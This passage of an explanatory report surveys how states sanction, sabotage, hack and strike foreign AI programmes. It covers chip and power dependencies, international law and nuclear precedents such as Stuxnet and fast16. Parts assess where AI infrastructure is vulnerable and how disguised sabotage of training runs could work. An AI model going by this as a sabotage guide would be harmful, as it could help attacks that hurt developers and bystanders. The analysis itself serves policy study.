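# How states disrupt and attack foreign AI programmes: sanctions, cyber operations, sabotage and strikes

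## What an AI programme depends on, and which rules protect it

An AI programme consists of the people, chips, data centres, power, data, software and money that a company or state uses to build and run AI systems. Its central activity is the training run, a computation that runs on many chips for weeks or months and produces a model. The finished model is a very long list of numbers called the model weights.

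States have begun to act against such programmes abroad. The United States has restricted sales of American technology to Chinese AI companies since 2019. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Some analysts expect more severe action if a rival comes close to AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

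### The parts, and how long each takes to replace

Chips have the most concentrated supply of anything an AI programme depends on. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the sole supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, according to MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy. Each machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

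Some parts of this supply chain have more slack than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. So if processors ran short, AI companies could probably outbid phone and laptop makers, but for memory and packaging they would mostly be bidding against each other. Production takes only about 16 weeks from processor fabrication to shipment, but the queue is long. In its 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

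A country without access to these suppliers fares much worse. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, Epoch AI calculates.

AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's count from customs records. Epoch AI's ownership data show that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of a company's chips may be outside its home country. The Amazon buildings that Iran hit were in the Gulf, so an attack on one country may leave a company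 from another paying for the damage.

Data centres are large and cannot move. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need about $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre takes 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, provided that power and cooling are ready.

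Secrecy offers little protection, because satellite images show sites of this size. Companies can split a training run between several sites, which might protect it better, but Epoch AI expects most to keep training in one place for about two years because single data centres are growing fast enough to hold the largest runs.

Getting power to a data centre takes longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports from industry surveys that the shell of an American data centre goes up in 18 to 24 months, while the average wait for power is four years. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA. Large transformers take two to three years according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, and up to four years for high-capacity units in the United States according to ESS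 News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). These are waiting times for new orders in a crowded market. They probably overstate how long a repair would take, because a government that treated a loss as an emergency could jump the queue or take equipment from another project.

Power also limits which countries can host a big programme. American AI data centres may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. According to Epoch AI, thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

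A company can serve a language model's users from another continent, because the model takes much longer to compose an answer than the signal takes to cross an ocean. The company still needs working cables, and in October 2026 Iran's security chief threatened the Gulf's undersea cables and data centres. A repair ship usually mends a cut cable within weeks, but it may not be able to enter a war zone.

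Unlike all of this, data and model weights can exist in many copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An attacker who wants to destroy the weights has to reach every copy, while a thief needs only one and leaves the owner's copy intact. Recovery depends on backups. After the strikes in the Gulf, most of Amazon's customers resumed work from copies elsewhere, but Amazon could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites. Corrupted data may be worse than lost data, since a developer can train on it for weeks before noticing.

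Nobody publishes a lead time for skilled people, but a doctorate takes four years or more, and the most valuable knowledge comes from experience training large models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing *The Economist*, names China and the United States as the leaders in top AI research. Losing skilled people can do severe damage even when nobody attacks them. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that Russia's AI sector has suffered from the departure of engineers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and from a lack of advanced chips.

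Money is the easiest part of an AI programme to replace while investors stay optimistic. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise another 75% in 2026. The companies can't fund this much themselves, so the pace of building now depends on lenders' confidence. An attacker can weaken that confidence without destroying much, and the cost of insuring data centres in the Gulf has already risen.

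### The instruments, from sanctions to missiles

Sanctions are the mildest instrument. They are legal measures that cut named people, companies or states off from money, trade or travel. Export controls work in a similar way, and forbid or require a licence for the sale of goods and technology abroad. Spying is the next step up, and takes information but leaves the programme running. Sabotage is deliberate damage, usually covert, by insiders, altered equipment or cyber operations. Cyber operations are actions through computer networks to spy on, interrupt or corrupt another party's systems. A state can also use them to disrupt a programme without trying to hide the effect. The most severe instrument is a kinetic strike, which is an attack by physical force, such as with a missile or a drone.

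| Instrument | Speed | Deniability | Reversibility | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export controls | Legal effect at once; real effect over months or years | None, since they work by publication | High: a government can lift them, though lost time stays lost | Moderate: customers, suppliers and staff lose business |
| Spying | Months or years of patient access | High | Nothing to repair, but nobody can recall a stolen copy | Low |
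| Covert sabotage | Long preparation; the effect may stay hidden for months | High at first, lower once investigators find the cause | Mixed: a developer can restart a run but must replace broken machines | Low if it stays contained; malicious software can spread |
| Overt cyber disruption | Long preparation; effect within minutes or hours | Partial: the victim sees the attack but may not be able to prove its source | Fairly high, unless the attacker destroys data or equipment | Moderate to high where other customers share the machines |
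| Kinetic strike | Effect within hours | Low, though proxies can blur it | Very low: rebuilding takes months or years | High: deaths, fires and loss of everyday services |

The considerations in these columns conflict. A state that wants to avoid retaliation will prefer a deniable act, but a rival that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault receives no warning from it. A strike sends a clear message but does the most harm to people who have nothing to do with AI. Two of the three Yandex sites ran ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the strikes hampered email, payments and navigation across Russia.

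### Why a state might act

Two motives concern AI itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that states could fear a rival's strategic advantage from advanced AI, or fear that the rival will build a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that they cannot control. A credible promise not to use AI for conquest would ease the first fear but not the second, because an accident in a friendly country could be just as dangerous. A state with the second fear might therefore have reason to act even against an ally. The strength of this motive depends on how likely a government thinks loss of control is, which is disputed. Barnett and Scher regard it as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, but a government that thinks it unlikely has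 little reason to risk sabotaging a rival to prevent it.

Barnett and Scher doubt that leaders would destroy data centres, because doing so would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China, and past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Of their three examples, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work happened in wartime, but the cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea took place without open war.

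A state already at war may attack its enemy's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupting the economy, retaliating, or hindering an army that uses the same computers. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations article expects this to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far from leading it.

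The remaining motive is to punish a company for what it has done. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List over their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Foreign organisations on the list may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A government with this motive usually imposes sanctions, because the company can in principle change its conduct and the government can then lift them.

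### The legal terms, in one invented case

International law protects a private AI company mainly through the state where its buildings stand. Suppose a company in one country, Beland, is seven weeks into a training run when a military cyber unit from another country, Arland, enters its systems and halts the computation. The company reloads its last saved copy and loses three days of work, but no machine is damaged and nobody is hurt.

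Beland first has to establish who did it, which is called attribution. Under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in articles of 2001, a state is answerable for its own organs, such as an army unit, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If Arland was behind the act, and the act breached a duty it owed to Beland, Arland must end it and make good the damage.

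The duty breached might be the one in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Charter does not define force, but many governments that have published a view on cyber operations count an operation as force if it causes destruction or death on a scale comparable to a conventional attack. Three lost days of computing would hardly qualify. If the intruders had instead started a fire that killed two technicians, Beland would have a strong case.

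Even then, Beland could not necessarily strike back. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, but the United States claims the right against any unlawful use of force. On either view, the response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Security Council.

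For the milder version of the case, Beland would more likely turn to the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic policy. The rule plausibly applies if Arland stopped the run to make Beland's government abandon its AI plans. The argument is weaker if Arland only wanted to delay a private competitor, because the rule requires coercion of a state. If the unit had copied the weights and left, Beland could prosecute the spies under its own criminal law, but no general rule of international law forbids peacetime spying as such.

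A state may still respond to a breach that falls short of an armed attack. It may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that aim to make the offending state return to its obligations. For example, Beland might suspend a trade concession that it owes Arland under a treaty. The measure has to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Beland needs no such justification to expel Arland's diplomats, since any state may do that at any time. Many sanctions are lawful for the same reason, though some break treaty promises and need their own defence.

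The ban on force and the right of self-defence belong to the law on going to war, which governs whether a state may use force. If Arland and Beland had already been fighting, the law on conduct in war would have applied as well. That law allows attacks only on military objectives, broadly the things that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss gives the attacker a definite advantage. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war, so a country that is lawfully defending itself can still carry out an unlawful strike.

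Arland might reply that it acted in self-defence, because Beland's model would have given Beland military dominance within two years. An attack on those grounds is preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one the state believes is imminent. Some governments and lawyers accept pre-emption in narrow circumstances, but few accept prevention, because accepting it could make almost any growing power a lawful target.

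This distinction is harder to apply to AI. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the period a country would need to advance in secret beyond a permitted level of AI, and they argue that rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond within that period. If it shrank to a few weeks, a government that waited for clear signs of an attack might be too late to stop the programme. During those weeks, however, the training run would have harmed nobody, and neither side would know for certain what the finished model could do.

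## Strikes, sabotage and killings against nuclear programmes, 1981 to 2025

Governments have already had to choose between striking a suspected nuclear weapons programme early and waiting for proof, and a few chose to strike. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys countries that bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. But the record goes back far enough to ask how long each attack delayed the programme it targeted.

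A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium, which it can make in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which it usually makes in centrifuges. It then has to design a device that makes the material explode, a stage called weaponisation. Attackers have targeted reactors, centrifuges and weaponisation work, with quite different results.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel believed the reactor would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and France never replaced the reactor. Defenders of the raid say it is the reason Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

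Historians dispute how much of a threat the reactor posed. Sceptics argue that Israel removed a smaller danger than it feared, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried.

Iraq's response is an even greater problem for those who defend the raid. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer argues from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the nuclear site at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, and by 1987 Iraq had started on weaponisation. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability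 a decade after the raid. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore depends on what Saddam intended in 1981. If he had already decided to build one, the raid closed off the quicker route and may have delayed him by several years. If he had not, it delayed nothing and led him to start a weapons programme. Braut-Hegghammer's account supports the second reading, though Saddam's intentions are hard to establish decades later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as a case of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

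Osirak may not be typical, since Syria does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed there in 2007. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* offers a possible explanation: a limited strike may halt a programme for a time, but a state that already has advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts and taking them underground.

### The attack on China that never came

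Twenty years before the attack on Osirak, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear facilities and sending covert paramilitary teams against them, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials. The most detailed account is Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

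In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues on the president's mind. That summer Kennedy instructed his envoy Averell Harriman to raise China's programme with the Soviet leadership in Moscow. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering a joint military strike or had no particular plan. The Soviets showed no interest in acting jointly against the programme.

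Meanwhile, State Department officials concluded in a study of October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would change very little. It need not restrict how the United States responded to aggression in Asia, and even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic imbalance between the two arsenals, as The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts. The officials expected China to continue its border wars and support for revolutionaries much as before. They thought the bomb's direct military value lay in deterring an attack on Chinese territory, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive.

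Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The title of the article in The Diplomat probably overstates the study's influence, since the lack of a Soviet partner also made an attack less attractive. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China carried out its first test the following month.

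The United States did not delay the Chinese bomb at all, and the bomb did not lead to the war that some officials had feared. Officials could not have known this in advance, so the outcome doesn't prove that restraint was safe. But they estimated what the weapon would let China do, and did not treat its existence alone as a reason for war.

### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. A Dutch agent secretly installed it there in autumn 2007, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors while showing the operators normal readings, so that they would blame their own machines. Lawyers disagree about whether this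 was a use of force.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) is the source of the usual figure for the damage. They compared successive inspection reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. In the worst-affected part of the plant, operators had disconnected 11 of 18 groups of centrifuges.

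Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of centrifuges of this type could fail in a normal year, but Albright and colleagues thought that this many failures in so short a time needed another explanation. They called the link to Stuxnet preliminary because poor manufacturing might also explain the losses and they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the Washington think tank that published their work, was attributing the loss to Stuxnet without these caveats.

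Estimates of the delay differ widely. American officials claimed that Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in *Inquiries Journal*. But Iran's production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. Albright and colleagues wrote in a February 2011 update, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium. That stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed, and may in hindsight have benefited Iran on balance.

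Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The inspectors' reports allow a rough check of how many centrifuges were working. In August 2010 six groups in the damaged area, or about 980 centrifuges, were still out of action. By November Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges running, though not necessarily in the same area. So it took Iran most of a year to restore the capacity it had lost. The officials' longer estimate might still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but nobody can check how fast it would have expanded, and the officials were assessing their own side's operation.

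Stuxnet also spread far beyond Iran, and Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American infrastructure, perhaps with a modified copy of it. But its discovery made Iranian engineers suspicious of their own equipment, which may have slowed them in ways inspectors could not measure. People who propose deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage have since cited Stuxnet as a precedent.

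More destructive attacks on Natanz followed. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened plant for assembling centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. In April 2021, an explosion and blackout damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Within days, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, far closer to weapons grade than before, and called this its response to the sabotage.

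### fast16 and the false calculations

SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (April 2026) describes fast16, another piece of sabotage software from the same period. Its main components carry dates from 2005. It altered engineering programs as a computer loaded them, so they produced slightly wrong results. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer.

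SentinelOne, an American security company, could not identify all the programs that fast16 targeted and named no victim. In a follow-up, *Fast16*, another security company, Symantec, confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. In these programs, fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and two of its three methods took effect once the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains only when an implosion compresses it. Symantec concludes that the purpose was "almost certainly" to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

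The victim is less certain. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but David Albright, the expert it quotes, says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The evidence about the attacker is circumstantial too. A leaked US National Security Agency tool included an instruction for operators to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests that the agency or an ally had made it. The Chinese security company Antiy disputes SentinelOne's presentation of the case and, in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, treats the disclosure itself as a show of strength.

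Nobody has established what fast16 achieved. Albright thinks it made sound designs look like failures, which would have wasted time and damaged morale. Symantec leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just odd numbers. Its researchers found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding support for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had noticed something wrong and gone back to the older version, and the attackers followed. If Iran was the target, any delay would be hard to isolate, because its weapons work was already struggling with design problems and US intelligence later judged that Iran had halted it in 2003.

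SentinelOne's claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet is also too strong. Stuxnet became public in 2010, but its makers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, so the two were in development at about the same time.

### The killing of scientists, and the war of June 2025

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and later led Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli officials regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, was killed in an ambush near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel for these killings.

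The effect of the killings on Iran's nuclear programme is hard to separate from that of Stuxnet and sanctions, which hit Iran in the same years. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout the first series, so the killings did not stop enrichment. They may have done more harm to weapons design, which depends on fewer people and leaves less for inspectors to count. Fakhrizadeh's death also had a political effect that Israel would not have wanted. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20%, which Iran resumed in January 2021.

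During a 12-day war in June 2025, Israel bombed nuclear sites across Iran and, by Israeli officials' count, killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. The United States also bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concluded that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment programme, and that the attacks on weapons facilities and personnel would complicate any attempt to build a bomb. Israeli officials claimed that losing so many experts at once would set Iran back years.

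The assessment also listed what remained, including uranium enriched to 60% and centrifuges that Iran had made but not installed. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, said that the length of the delay was uncertain and that Iran was now more likely than ever to work at secret sites.

The attackers did not treat the problem as solved for long. The US government said in June 2025 that it had "obliterated" the key facilities, but President Trump justified a new bombing campaign in early 2026 by citing an imminent nuclear threat, as Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) points out. The second campaign did little new damage to the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins. It mainly targeted weaponisation work, including a site suspected of a key role in Iran's attempts to recover after June 2025, according to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International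 Security that The Jerusalem Post reported. The strikes also killed more of the programme's personnel, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026).

The same governments decided to attack again less than nine months after the first round. The short interval reflects their fear rather than Iran's progress, since Iran was probably still a long way from rebuilding its enrichment plants. But five months into the second campaign, Iran still had enough 60% enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further, according to IAEA estimates in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* explains that removing that stock would probably take a large ground operation, possibly at several sites.

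Sabotage looks less effective against Iran over the longer term. By the first half of 2025, after nearly two decades of covert attacks, concern was growing that Iran could make weapon-grade uranium within days, Albright said in a discussion hosted by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The biggest reduction in Iran's stock before the war came from negotiation. Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and rebuilt the stock only after the United States left the agreement in 2018. Zero Day says Stuxnet was meant to buy time to bring Iran back to negotiations. It may have helped, although sanctions were also pushing Iran to negotiate.

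### What carries over to AI

Sabotage disguised as bad luck could also work well against AI programmes. Centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that a few more failures raised no alarm, and large training runs also suffer frequent hardware faults and disappointing results. A state appears to have been falsifying another country's computations as early as 2005, using fast16. SentinelOne notes that engineers could have caught this by checking their calculations on a separate system. An AI developer can do the same for small parts of a training run, but repeating the whole run would roughly double its cost. The delay would depend mostly on how soon the developer noticed the sabotage, because it could return to a copy saved before the corruption started.

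Some victims can replace destroyed hardware more easily than others. Iran could not buy centrifuges ready-made, so it built them from a limited supply of parts, some of which it had to smuggle in. A large American company can buy new chips if it is willing to wait or outbid others. A Chinese company under export controls is in a position more like Iran's, so the same attack might set it back much further.

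Model weights are roughly comparable to Iran's surviving uranium, since both preserve the most expensive part of the work after the facility that produced them is destroyed. But a company can also copy its weights, which Iran can't do with uranium, so a strike on a data centre probably can't deprive the owner of a finished model.

Killing scientists would probably achieve even less against AI than it did against Iran. Bomb design is secret, and a small group can hold much of what a country knows about it, while AI researchers publish many of their methods and take the rest with them when they change employers. A company might struggle for a while without the few people who led its largest training runs. But they would be civilians, some probably citizens of other countries, and killing them could bring those countries into the conflict.

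Iraq's move to a secret nuclear programme is only a partial precedent for AI, because a large AI data centre is much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. But after an attack, a government could still take over a company's work, classify it and put soldiers around the buildings. Rivals would then know less about the programme than they do now, when the company announces its models and sells access to them.

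Sabotage may also be less effective against AI because there are more competitors. Israel could concentrate on one reactor in Iraq and one national programme in Iran, and any month it gained was a month without an enemy bomb. Several private companies are building advanced AI in the United States alone, so a state that sabotaged one of them might only put another in the lead.

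## Sanctions and blacklists against AI companies and people, 2019 to 2026

Governments have used legal measures against foreign AI companies far more often than malware or bombs. In September 2025 the US Entity List held about 3,400 names, about 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. The United States has imposed most of the measures against AI companies because American companies design the leading AI chips and most large banks need access to dollars.

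### How each tool works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) may add an organisation to its Entity List when officials reasonably believe that the organisation acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from several departments decides. Once the bureau publishes the name, officials will probably refuse any licence to supply the organisation. A listed organisation keeps its bank accounts and can still sell to Americans, but it loses its legal supply of American chips, servers and design software.

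The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad. Suppose a blacklisted Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip never passes through the United States, but it can count as a direct product of American technology because the factory makes it with American software and machines, in which case the factory needs an American licence to deliver it. After the United States tightened this rule against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In October 2023 the United States applied the rule to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

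The Treasury can freeze assets, which is harsher. Once its sanctions office names a person or company, Americans must block any of the target's property they hold and generally may not deal with the target, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026). Foreign banks often refuse to serve the target too, because they fear losing access to dollars.

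On 31 December 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that it accused of working with Russian military intelligence to influence that year's American election. The Treasury said the group had used generative AI to produce false stories quickly and had spread them through websites that imitated news outlets. It also said the group had built its own server for AI tools so that foreign hosting companies could not block its work. The freeze could do little about a server in Russia, so its main effect was probably to accuse the group publicly and to deter people abroad from working for it.

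The United States has banned Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies. In December 2021 the Treasury barred them from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, days before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it before the end of the month. Since January 2025 a broader rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or mass surveillance, or that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

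In October 2019 the State Department restricted visas for Chinese officials it held responsible for repression in Xinjiang. Since 2020 the United States has also refused visas to many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. The student ban may also hurt the United States, because some of those students would have stayed to work for American AI companies.

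Prosecutors who indict someone eventually need evidence that will convince a jury. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while he secretly worked with two companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Ding was living in California, where the police could arrest him, but an indictment has much less effect on someone who stays in a country that will not extradite them.

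### Listing a company, and controlling a country

The AI listings of October 2019 were part of a batch of 28 organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu (face recognition), iFlytek (speech recognition) and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under American export rules. WorldECR (2019) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed a joint research project with SenseTime because of the listing.

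A company sanctioned by name has a reason to change its conduct, but also to operate under another name. When the United States listed the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives formed a company called Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. In 2023 the United States listed the parent company of Inspur, China's leading cloud provider. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with the parent's subsidiaries, one of which moved its registered address about two kilometres away from the parent. In March 2025, nearly six years after listing Sugon, the United States added Nettrix, six Inspur subsidiaries and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

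In October 2022 the bureau began to control sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, along with the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. Under a country-wide control, the bureau doesn't have to accuse a buyer of anything, and buyers can't escape by registering a new company in China. But the control also restricts buyers who have done nothing wrong, and the bureau has to set technical limits that determine which chips are forbidden. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same computing power. A year later the bureau replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to stop dealers from shipping chips through them,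 according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and in July it allowed them again. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Under one of the conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to customers in the United States.

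### The rule on subsidiaries

On 29 September 2025 the bureau tried to cover companies like Nettrix and the Inspur subsidiaries with a general rule. Its new Affiliates Rule would automatically extend the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau adds stakes together, so the rule would cover a company in which one listed party held 30% and another held 20%. Exporters would have to find out who owned a customer as well as check its name against a list.

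Because the new rule tests ownership, a listed company could still control a business through board seats while holding less than half of it. It could also avoid the rule by selling the business. Liu (2025) recounts in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* that a congressional report had criticised the Entity List as ineffective and pointed to Huawei's 2020 sale of its phone brand Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government. The new rule would probably not have applied to Honor either, unless listed parties held half of the consortium.

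The rule applied for six weeks. In November 2025, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States suspended it for a year, and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China also promised general export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite, according to the National Law Review (2025).

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the bureau extended it to 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). The bureau has not repealed or revised the rule, so the restrictions will return when the extension ends unless the bureau acts again.

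Individual listings also became part of US-China bargaining. An interagency committee approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but officials held the listings back to avoid a clash with Beijing, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). As of June 2026, the United States had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. A company in DeepSeek's position might reasonably conclude that being listed depends more on US-China trade talks than on its own conduct, which weakens the list as a way to influence companies.

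### Stolen secrets, copied models and rented chips

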